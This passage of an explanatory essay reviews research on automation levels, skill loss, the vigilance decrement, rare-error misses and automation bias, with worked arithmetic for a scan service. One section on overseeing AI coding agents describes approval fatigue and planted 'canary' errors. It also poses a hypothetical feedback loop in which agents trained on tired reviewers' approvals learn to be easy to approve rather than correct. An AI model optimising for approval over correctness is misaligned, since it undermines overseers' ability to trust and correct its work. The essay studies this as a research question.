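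This is a popular result, and it would be very useful to designers if it were secure. But only two of the six experiments measured the return to manual control at all. Their taus were −0.82 and −1, and the same research group in Berlin ran both. (The six taus for routine performance average +0.74 rather than +0.68, so there may also be a slip in the published figure.)

One of the two is the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, whose details don't support a boundary between analysing and choosing. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One group had no aid. A second received a diagnosis of each fault, a third also received a list of actions to take, and for a fourth the computer carried out the actions once the student agreed. After three 40-minute blocks with their aids, the students had to work without them.

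The second and third groups both controlled the system better by hand than they had at the start. Only the fourth group did slightly worse, which is why this experiment has a tau of −0.82. If the danger began where the computer started to recommend actions, the third group should have had more trouble than the second. The effect appeared only in how long the oxygen level stayed out of range, not in the speed or accuracy of diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues themselves call the evidence weak.

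A simple explanation for the pattern is that the groups got different amounts of practice. The second and third groups still had to carry out every repair themselves, so they got two more hours of practice, while the fourth group, which had the most automation, got none. If so, the fourth group missed the chance to improve their skill rather than losing skill they already had.

Better evidence for the boundary comes from cases where the machine keeps running but gives wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on their aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended an action. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern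 for military command decisions. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, though, people accepted a wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three aids tested.

A higher degree of automation doesn't necessarily make people passive, either. Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. People recovered better from a breakdown after using the second aid, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. However, the two aids put people under different time pressure, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

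### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four, which used military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots. The taus for routine performance in those four were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, which average close to zero. Only one of the four measured the return to manual control, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the meta-analysis may predict how students do on simple tasks after a few hours of training, but offers little support for predictions about complex work.

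They are right that there is little evidence on professionals. But four experiments with such different results cannot rule out a trade-off, particularly when three of them did not measure what happens after a breakdown. In one of the four, the icing experiment, pilots suffered more from wrong advice when the aid was more automated. That result is missing from the manual-control column because the aid never stopped working.

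Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also had their own evidence from two decades of research with nuclear power plant simulators, and reviewed four studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In one, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers picked out 17 occasions on which operators had probably lost track of the plant, and had experts examine them. They concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

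In another study, researchers tried to use records of what the equipment and operators had done to calculate how automated six realistic scenarios were. They could justify almost any classification by changing the formula. This is a problem for the whole approach, because nobody can test whether more automation causes trouble unless they can tell which of two situations is more automated.

The other two studies compared paper procedures with computerised ones that automated different amounts of the work. In the first, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures, and the researchers found no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance during failures. However, most participants were engineers who worked alone, and they did not have to use the computer. The second, which appears to be the experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*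 (2019), used licensed crews. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers again found no effect on workload or on how the crews handled failures.

Wickens and colleagues made several objections to this experiment:

- The thing that failed was a valve in the plant. The computerised procedures kept working, and a better aid should help people to deal with a stuck valve.
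- The researchers had no measure of routine performance, so they could not test for a trade-off between routine and failure performance.
- They measured situation awareness by asking which readings were important. An operator may know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open.
- Only eight crews took part in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference.
- The operators' own ratings did fit the prediction. They reported more trouble of the out-of-the-loop kind with more automation.

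The most serious objection is that crews who handled a stuck valve with working procedures were showing routine performance, not failure performance. Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have seen it that way at first, because their 2018 table lists the experiment's task performance as routine. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the automation itself fails.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) argues that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly, and describes three aviation incidents that do not fit the usual definition. This is a fair point about accidents, which often involve more than a machine that stops, but it also means the two sides are partly arguing about different events.

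Results from nuclear control rooms are mixed. Tao, a Chinese nuclear engineer, compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. With the most automated procedures, operators performed well and had less mental work, but were less aware of the situation.

David Kaber, who ran the coloured-box experiment with Endsley, took a middle position in a 2018 article that started much of the debate. As Jamieson and Skraaning report, he admitted that levels of automation had often predicted performance poorly. But he found them useful and thought researchers should be reluctant to discard them before they had something better to offer designers. He wanted more detailed levels that described how people respond to each one in normal and abnormal conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that this would require huge amounts of data that nobody has, and that 65 years is a long time to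 wait for a theory to mature.

They also pointed to engineers who had tried the idea and given it up. Several airlines started with a strict ladder of automation levels for their pilots, but dropped it because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fit it. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Even Sheridan, who helped invent the ten-level scale, doubted there could be a science of dividing work between people and machines. In a comment quoted in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he expected large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

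*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) gave levels of automation a more modest role. Designers would use them at the start of a project to list possible divisions of work and consider how people would cope if the automation failed. Later they would test prototypes and add data from real use. This seems to me a sensible reading of the evidence on both sides, because nobody has to trust a prediction about professionals that was based on studies of students.

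### How rare do failures have to be?

Whether a trade-off is worth making depends on how often the machine fails. Let *G* be the gain from automation in each case where the machine works, *L* the loss in each case where it fails, and *f* the share of cases in which it fails. Automation pays as long as

$$(1-f)\,G - f\,L > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad f < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If each success gains 1 unit and each failure loses 200, automation produces a net gain only when fewer than 1 case in 201 fails. Suppose the scan service automates 10,000 decisions. With 49 failures, it gains 9,951 units and loses 9,800, for a net gain of 151. With 50 failures, which means the program is right 99.5% of the time, it gains 9,950 units and loses 10,000, for a net loss of 50.

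Comparing a program only with no automation can mislead a designer who has other options. A more modest program might only mark suspicious patches. It would gain 0.6 units per scan, because it saves less time. It would lose 50 units per failure, because a radiologist still looks at every scan and limits the damage. The table shows the net result for 10,000 scans, compared with reading them all by hand. All the numbers are invented.

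| Failures per 10,000 scans | Program marks patches | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5,494 | +7,990 |
| 40 | +3,976 | +1,960 |
| 150 | −1,590 | −20,150 |

With 40 failures, letting the program decide is still better than having no program, but only about half as good as letting it mark patches. Letting it decide is best only while failures stay below 1 in 376. Between that rate and about 1 in 84, letting it mark patches is best, and above that, reading the scans by hand is best.

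The loss per failure also depends on how often people catch failures. Suppose a failure causes a loss of 400 units if nobody notices it and no loss if a radiologist catches it. If radiologists catch half of the failures, the average loss is 200 units. If they get out of practice and catch only a quarter, the average loss rises to 300 and the limit falls from 1 in 201 to 1 in 301. The limit that a service calculated when it bought the program could therefore be out of date a few years later, even if the program's accuracy hadn't changed.

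Showing that failures are rare enough also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 201, the service would need about 600 cases in a row without a failure, drawn from the kind of work the program will do, and someone would have to establish the right answer for each one.

### Loss of skill

Some of the most direct evidence that people get worse at unaided work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can help doctors detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

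The study included 1,443 patients at four Polish centres, all of whom had colonoscopies without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the patients examined in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those examined in the three months after. The medical news site HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true drop could be anywhere from slight to severe.

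This observational study compared two periods, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between them. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the odds 31% lower after AI was introduced, but this adjustment cannot account for differences that nobody recorded.

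Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a growth. They may have got used to the program's help and searched less carefully when it was off. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance was part of the reason. If the doctors were only searching less carefully, they may only need a reminder rather than the practice needed to regain a lost skill.

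The benefit of using AI was also uncertain. According to a news summary on the blog Awesome Capital (2025), doctors using AI did not find adenomas in significantly more patients than doctors had before its introduction. The tool may still have been useful, but doctors at these centres may have become worse at working without it while gaining little from using it.

Other evidence is more hopeful. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, describes their findings as a reassuring signal. The two findings could both be right. A program that points out a growth the doctor has overlooked gives immediate feedback, and Bainbridge thought people needed feedback to build up knowledge. Whether doctors learn from the program might depend on whether they search for growths themselves before looking at its marks or wait for the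 marks to appear.

Strauch reports that a lack of manual practice contributed to at least one aviation accident. Kaber sees a similar danger in cars. Drivers keep their skills by dealing with common, minor hazards, but automation takes these over first and leaves drivers to handle harder ones with little warning. If drivers' skills fade faster than engineers can automate the harder cases, the roads may become more dangerous for a while, even though each version of the automation is better than the last.

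The scan service could guard against this by having radiologists read one scan in twenty without the program. It would lose a twentieth of the routine gain, or about 500 units per 10,000 scans in the earlier example. The radiologists would stay in practice, and the service could see whether their unaided reading was getting worse before it had to rely on them alone.

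## Why do people miss rare errors when their job is to watch?

Bainbridge's point that attention slips within about half an hour goes back to research on wartime radar. In the Second World War, British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for small blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review, reports that the aircrews had extensive training and strong reasons to concentrate, but missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

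### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth (1948) replaced the radar screen with a pointer that moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock. It moved the same distance every second, except for an occasional jump of twice that distance, which the person watching had to report. There were 12 double jumps in 20 minutes according to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, or about 12 in half an hour according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. At either rate, at least 99% of the movements were ordinary.

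Over a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, shows results from three laboratories. In the one with the highest detection rates, people detected about 85% of signals at the start and 75% at the end. So they missed about 15% even when fresh, and time on watch accounted for less than half of the misses at the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to just above 50%.

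### Why does detection fall?

One explanation is that watching is hard work, because judging every movement uses up mental resources and the watcher has no chance to restore them. Another is that watching is too easy, so the mind wanders. A third is that people see the signals as well as before but have become more reluctant to report them, which signal detection theory describes as a stricter criterion.

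Changing the pace of a task helps to separate overwork from boredom. People miss more signals when ordinary events come faster, even when the share of signals stays the same. This fits overwork, since a faster task leaves less time for daydreaming. But when Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours, performance declined little or not at all over time, though people missed many signals throughout. This fits boredom better. Jerison, however, found that people watching three displays at once began to get worse from the first signal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the effects of complexity "perplexing".

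Researchers agree more about the criterion. People who become stricter should report fewer real signals and raise fewer false alarms, and this usually happens. *The vigilance decrement* describes a study by Parasuraman (1979) in which hits and false alarms both fell in all four versions of a listening task. Sensitivity fell only in the version where sounds came every two seconds and listeners had to notice when one was slightly louder than usual.

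After analysing 30 studies, Craig suggested that people adopt a stricter criterion because they start by expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer until they report about as many as occur. If so, part of the decrement comes from learning how rare the signals are.

Whether people also lose sensitivity is harder to establish. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions and found a loss in most of them. Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that many of these losses could be artefacts, because people in vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms. Suppose someone becomes stricter, and their false alarms fall from 1 in 1,000 ordinary events to 1 in 5,000. An experimenter who shows 200 ordinary events in each period will probably see no false alarms in either. Hits fall while false alarms seem to stay the same, so the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity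 even though the person has only become stricter.

Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, they added a few animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. Comparing responses to the two kinds of animal, they found that people had adopted a stricter criterion for responding but had not lost sensitivity. Fraulini and colleagues replied that this argument ignored much of the earlier research, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees that it does not justify concluding that sensitivity is preserved in all tasks.

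The usual measures of criterion and sensitivity can't identify lapses of attention. A person who stops looking for a minute reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall, and the result looks like a mixture of a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani (2021) got around this by varying the strength of the signals. If people become stricter, they need a stronger signal before they say yes. If they lose sensitivity, their answers depend less sharply on signal strength. If they stop paying attention, they miss even the most obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a larger set of data, they found lapses of attention rather than a loss of sensitivity.

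There is good evidence for both mind-wandering and a stricter criterion, while lost sensitivity probably matters mainly in some fast or difficult tasks. The scan service could use the same method on its own readers. Readers who miss large, obvious tumours late in a session probably need a break, while those who miss only borderline ones may have become too reluctant to recall patients.

### Does the job create the problem?

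Hancock (*In Search of Vigilance*, 2013) argues that researchers and designers cause the vigilance decrement themselves. He calls it iatrogenic, a medical term for illness caused by treatment. People can concentrate for hours on something they have chosen and care about. But designers give them a display that they cannot influence and on which almost nothing happens, then treat their inattention as a human weakness. On this view, designers should change the task before they try to change the person.

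People detect signals better when the signals last longer (up to about four seconds), stand out more or come at regular intervals. Fisk and Schneider found that performance did not decline over time once people had practised a task for several hundred trials and could do it automatically.

But the design of the job is probably not the whole explanation, because jumping spiders also get worse at detecting signals the longer they watch. In about 12 minutes their detection rate fell from 57% to 40%, while people's fell from about 80% to 70%. Caffeine reduced the decline in spiders. The spiders were also doing a task that somebody else had designed, though, so Hancock could reply that this proves little.

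A designer can make signals clearer but often cannot make them more common. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers in North American breast screening at three or four in every 1,000 women.

### When there is little to find

In screening, unlike in Mackworth's task, the image stays in view until the radiologist moves on, so looking away for a second can't make them miss a cancer. But rarity still makes radiologists more likely to miss cancers.

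In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a simplified version of searching luggage. The researchers varied only how often a tool appeared. When half of the images contained one, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when 10% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Suppose that a person reviews 10,000 items from a machine and misses its errors at the same rates:

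| Machine's error rate | Errors made | Share the reviewer misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

When the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the share of its errors that the reviewer misses rises from 16% to 30%. The final result is still much better, with 30 errors instead of 160. It would be better even if the reviewer caught nothing, since the improved machine makes only 100 errors. But anyone who assumed that the reviewer would still catch 84% of errors would expect only 16 to get through, not 30.

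Review also becomes less productive as errors become rarer, falling from about one error found per 12 items at the 10% error rate to about one per 143 at 1%. Whether it is still worth the money depends on how much harm each error does.

These numbers are illustrative, because people searching for tools are not checking a machine, but the general pattern is well established. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

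People also tend to stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Sometimes they press the "no" button out of habit, and they can catch some of these mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last answer.

How often each kind of target appears seems to matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. In a game where players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of them each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who is good at catching a machine's usual errors might therefore still miss a new kind.

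It is harder to say how many real cancers doctors miss for this reason. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher suggests that it may account for about half of the cancers missed in breast screening, but this is a rough estimate from a specially chosen set of cases.

### When the machine is usually right

A person who checks a machine also learns what to expect from it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied this with a flight simulation that Parasuraman later used to test handing tasks back to people. Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one.

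For some people, the computer caught a constant share of the faults, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. People whose computer alternated caught about four-fifths of the faults it missed, while those whose computer was constant caught only about a third. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. They caught nearly all the computer's failures, whether or not its reliability varied. So the failures were easy to see, and the people in the first experiment had missed them because they were attending to other tasks. Their misses differ from the vigilance decrement, which appears even when watching is a person's only job.

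The researchers called the problem complacency. They thought that people who find a machine predictable come to give it little attention and spend more on their other work, while people whose machine keeps changing never do. If this is right, a radiologist who has to answer the phone and supervise trainees while checking a program will probably miss more of its errors than an equally conscientious one who only checks.

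### Is it sensible to check less?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and Complacency* that researchers were wrong to treat a missed failure as proof of complacency. Someone with several things to watch should look least often at those that seldom go wrong, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss a failure that happens while they are looking elsewhere. Before calling anyone complacent, researchers have to work out how much checking would have been right.

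A simple calculation shows when this objection holds. Let *f* be the share of items on which the machine errs, *q* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of a check. Checking an item is worthwhile when

$$f\,q\,L > c.$$

Suppose a check costs 2 units, an uncaught error costs 200, and the reviewer detects errors at the rates found in the tool search. When 10% of items contain errors, the reviewer catches 84% of them, so a check saves 0.10 × 0.84 × 200 = 16.8 units on average and the reviewer should check everything. When 1% contain errors, the reviewer catches 70% of them, so a check saves only 0.01 × 0.70 × 200 = 1.4 units on average. That is less than the check costs, so a reviewer who stops checking is acting sensibly.

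If an uncaught error does 2,000 units of harm, however, a check at the 1% error rate is well worth making because it saves 14 units. People may disagree about which figure is right, partly because checks and errors affect them differently. The reviewer spends time checking, while the patient suffers if the program misses a cancer. A reviewer whose employer counts only finished scans might therefore be quite rational to check less often than the patient needs.

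Moray and Inagaki were right that researchers needed a standard, and Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) later supplied one in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. They worked out which readings a person would need to look at to confirm a computer's diagnosis, and recorded which ones people looked at. People generally checked less than they needed to. This method measures complacency directly, without inferring it from missed failures.

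The 1993 results are also hard to explain as sensible checking. Some people had a steady computer that missed 7 of every 16 faults, more than the variable computer missed on average, so they had the most reason to check. Yet as a group, the people with steady computers did far worse than those with variable ones.

### Breaks and feedback

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for the vigilance decrement. When Mackworth gave people half an hour off after their first 30 minutes, their performance recovered completely. Shorter pauses can help too. Jenkins (1958) interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes, and their detection fell much less than that of people who worked without interruption.

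Mackworth also telephoned some people after an hour to tell them to try harder, and they immediately did better. The interruption probably helped them, rather than the encouragement. Telling people to expect more signals at a particular time made no difference, and *The vigilance decrement* concludes that urging people to concentrate did not work.

Rare errors are still a problem for a rested reviewer, and feedback can make the problem worse. Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing reduced the vigilance decrement. But Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted people's criterion more in experiments that gave feedback after every item. If nearly all the feedback confirms that there was no error, reviewers learn even faster that errors are rare. This comparison was between experiments that may have differed in other ways, but separate tests with road hazards and blood cells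 gave similar results.

Feedback can also have the opposite effect. In a simulated breast-screening task, Kunar and colleagues told people they had missed more cancers than they really had, and those people became too ready to report cancer. An employer who did this would be deceiving its staff and would get more false alarms.

Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly disappointed. Forcing people to wait before answering did not solve the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts of images with many targets and giving feedback on them, but this also increased false alarms.

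### Planting known errors

Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners when they have spotted a planted image. Authorities use the results to train screeners and identify those who need more training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

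In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Ts appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary displays. In one part, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T and, after the students answered, showed them where it was. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising significantly more false alarms.

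In the second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the researchers varied which letter they planted. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os.

A third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 students, helps to explain why. Detection rose from 68% to 76% when the researchers planted targets, four-fifths of which were the same letter. In displays with no target, students looked at about as many shapes as before (roughly 17 of 24), but they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. The planted targets changed where people looked rather than making them search longer.

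Becker and colleagues infer from the unchanged false alarms that sensitivity improved and the criterion stayed the same. But false alarms were so rare in the first two experiments that a small change in criterion would have been hard to see. Thomson and colleagues raised the same problem about vigilance research. The eye movements are better evidence for Becker and colleagues' interpretation.

Planting errors also takes up reviewers' time. To raise prevalence from 1% to 10%, a service with 100 real errors in 10,000 items would have to add 1,000 planted ones. If this cut the reviewer's miss rate from 30% to 16%, as in the tool search, the reviewer would catch 14 more real errors. Each would take about 71 extra checks, half the roughly 143 checks per error that ordinary reviewing takes at the 1% error rate. This assumes that the planted errors closely resemble the real ones, but a service that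 knew exactly what its machine's errors looked like could probably correct many of them automatically.

The same time could be spent having a second person read some of the items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Evidence is mixed on whether a second reader reduces the effect of low prevalence, and adding one costs far more than planting a few cases.

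### Reviewing the work of AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, give people a lot to watch. A coding agent may write and edit files for an hour and ask for permission every few minutes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. All the problems above could contribute to it, since the sessions are long, most requests are harmless, and the person usually has other work to do.

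Direct evidence is still limited. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Because the interviews rely on developers' own accounts of how they work, they don't measure how many errors developers miss.

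Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways for employers to notice failing attention. They have not tested them on people who oversee agents, and each sign could have an innocent cause:

| Proposed sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter, but the approval rate stays the same | The reviewer has stopped reading closely | The reviewer has become faster with practice |
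| Reviews take no longer when the agent's work is more complex | The reviewer is skimming | The agent explains complex work better |
| The reviewer overrules the agent less often | The reviewer has given up disagreeing | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| The reviewer asks for no more information when the stakes rise | The reviewer has stopped investigating | The reviewer already has enough information |

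The experiments by Becker and colleagues give some reason to watch review times, but not to rely on them alone. In the first two, students spent longer on displays without a target when they were finding more targets. In the third, they found more targets without spending any longer. An employer who looked only at the time would have missed that improvement, and could presumably miss a decline too.

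Planted errors are more informative, because the employer knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But one miss means little, since attentive reviewers also miss some errors. Suppose a reviewer's detection rate falls from 84% to 70%. An employer who accepts a false alarm about 5% of the time would need around 50 canaries for an 80% chance of noticing the fall. With one canary in every 100 items, the reviewer would have to check about 5,000 items first. Canaries are therefore better for comparing months or whole teams than for deciding whether a reviewer needs a break that day.

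Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks and sharing long jobs among several reviewers. Laboratory evidence going back decades supports breaks, though it comes from much simpler tasks than reviewing code. The paper acknowledges the risks that its monitoring measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit them. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look suspicious can leave the window open while doing something else.

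Inattentive approval might also affect the agents. Developers can use approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could produce agents whose work is easier to approve but no more correct. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop but do not measure whether it is happening.

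## Why do people accept a machine's wrong answer?

A reviewer who is rested and paying attention can still approve work that is wrong. One reason is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to omission errors, such as when a radiologist misses a tumour because the program did not mark it, and commission errors, such as when a radiologist recalls a healthy patient because the program wrongly recommended it.

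People also overlook things when they work without a machine, so an omission counts as automation bias only if the person would have noticed the problem alone. Researchers need a comparison group working without the machine to find that out.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) included such a group in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The simulation included 100 gauge and map events over a little more than an hour.

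Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave false instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Measure | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Share missed of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
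| Share followed of the 6 false instructions | 65% | None to follow |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid noticed nearly all six unannounced events, so the gauges and map were easy enough to read. Nine of the 39 students in the analysis of commission errors followed all six false instructions, and only one followed none.

Still, the aid improved the total score. With it, people gave 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and 6.2 fewer on the 12 where it failed, a gain of 0.13 per success and a loss of 0.52 per failure. By the break-even formula used earlier for the scan service, such an aid is worth having if it fails on fewer than about one event in five. This assumes that people would respond to a less reliable aid in the same way and that all errors matter equally, which they don't in a real cockpit.

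Blind trust does not explain the errors, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed on average that it announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%. Clinicians reading chest X-rays have also followed wrong advice after hearing that the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review.

Professional pilots make commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough reason to do so.

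### Partners, training and accountability

A second person might catch what the first one misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the gauges and map. The second student also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. Across the whole experiment, students missed about 31% of the unannounced events. Two people who each missed 31% independently would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the pairs should have done much better if their members had watched independently. Each student may have left the watching to the other, or the arithmetic may have kept the co-pilot too busy to help.

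The researchers also trained three groups of students differently. The first group heard that they could check the aid's instructions, and the second that they must. The third also heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.6 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.8 in the first group and 3.3 in the second. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference.

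Nothing the researchers tried reduced omission errors, possibly because an unannounced event gives people no reason to look at a particular moment, whereas a false instruction gives them something to check.

Holding people accountable for the result reduced errors in one experiment but not in another. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that it had no significant effect on pilots of highly automated aircraft. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter may not be able to make them feel much more accountable.

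### Attention or effort?

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, trace both complacency and automation bias to how people direct their attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to whatever the machine handles. How much less depends on how busy they are, how reliable the machine has been, and their general attitude to automation. Because the machine is usually right, neglecting it rarely causes harm, so people neglect it more.

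People may accept a machine's wrong answer because they don't look at the evidence, or because they look at it without taking it in. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found signs of both in studies using a simulated life-support system. They also found that some people made commission errors, meaning they followed the machine's wrong advice, after noticing contrary readings and discounting them.

Others put more weight on people's wish to save effort. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts, and the magazine adds that they may slack off when they share a job with a computer, as they do in groups. On this view, people have enough attention to check the machine but prefer not to make the effort.

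The two accounts make different predictions. If attention is the problem, people should make more errors when they have other tasks, and do better on those tasks as a result. Conscientious people should also make errors, because wanting to check doesn't give them more attention. If people are saving effort, they should check less when checking is harder and more when mistakes are more serious, and they may fail to check the machine even when they have nothing else to do.

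Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's complacency experiments favour the attention account, since people caught nearly all the computer's failures when watching it was their only task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, which fits the effort account. But harder checks also take more attention, so the attention account could also explain this finding.

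Neither account fits Skitka's students well. Those with the aid did not track the target significantly better than those without it, although they should have had attention to spare. They also did not report putting in less effort.

A third possibility is that people regard the computer as an authority. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine that a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students knew how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and had to choose which engine to shut down. On average they favoured neither source, and mostly followed the more reliable one. A similar test with a car gave the same average result.

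Skitka concluded that people who follow a false instruction have usually failed to check it, rather than checked it and then preferred the computer. That may be true of students reading gauges. But the students in the imaginary cockpit had nothing else to do, and they could see both pieces of evidence with a reliability figure for each. A person who doubts their own judgement and has only a vague idea of how good the machine is might well choose differently.

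### Radiologists who get wrong advice

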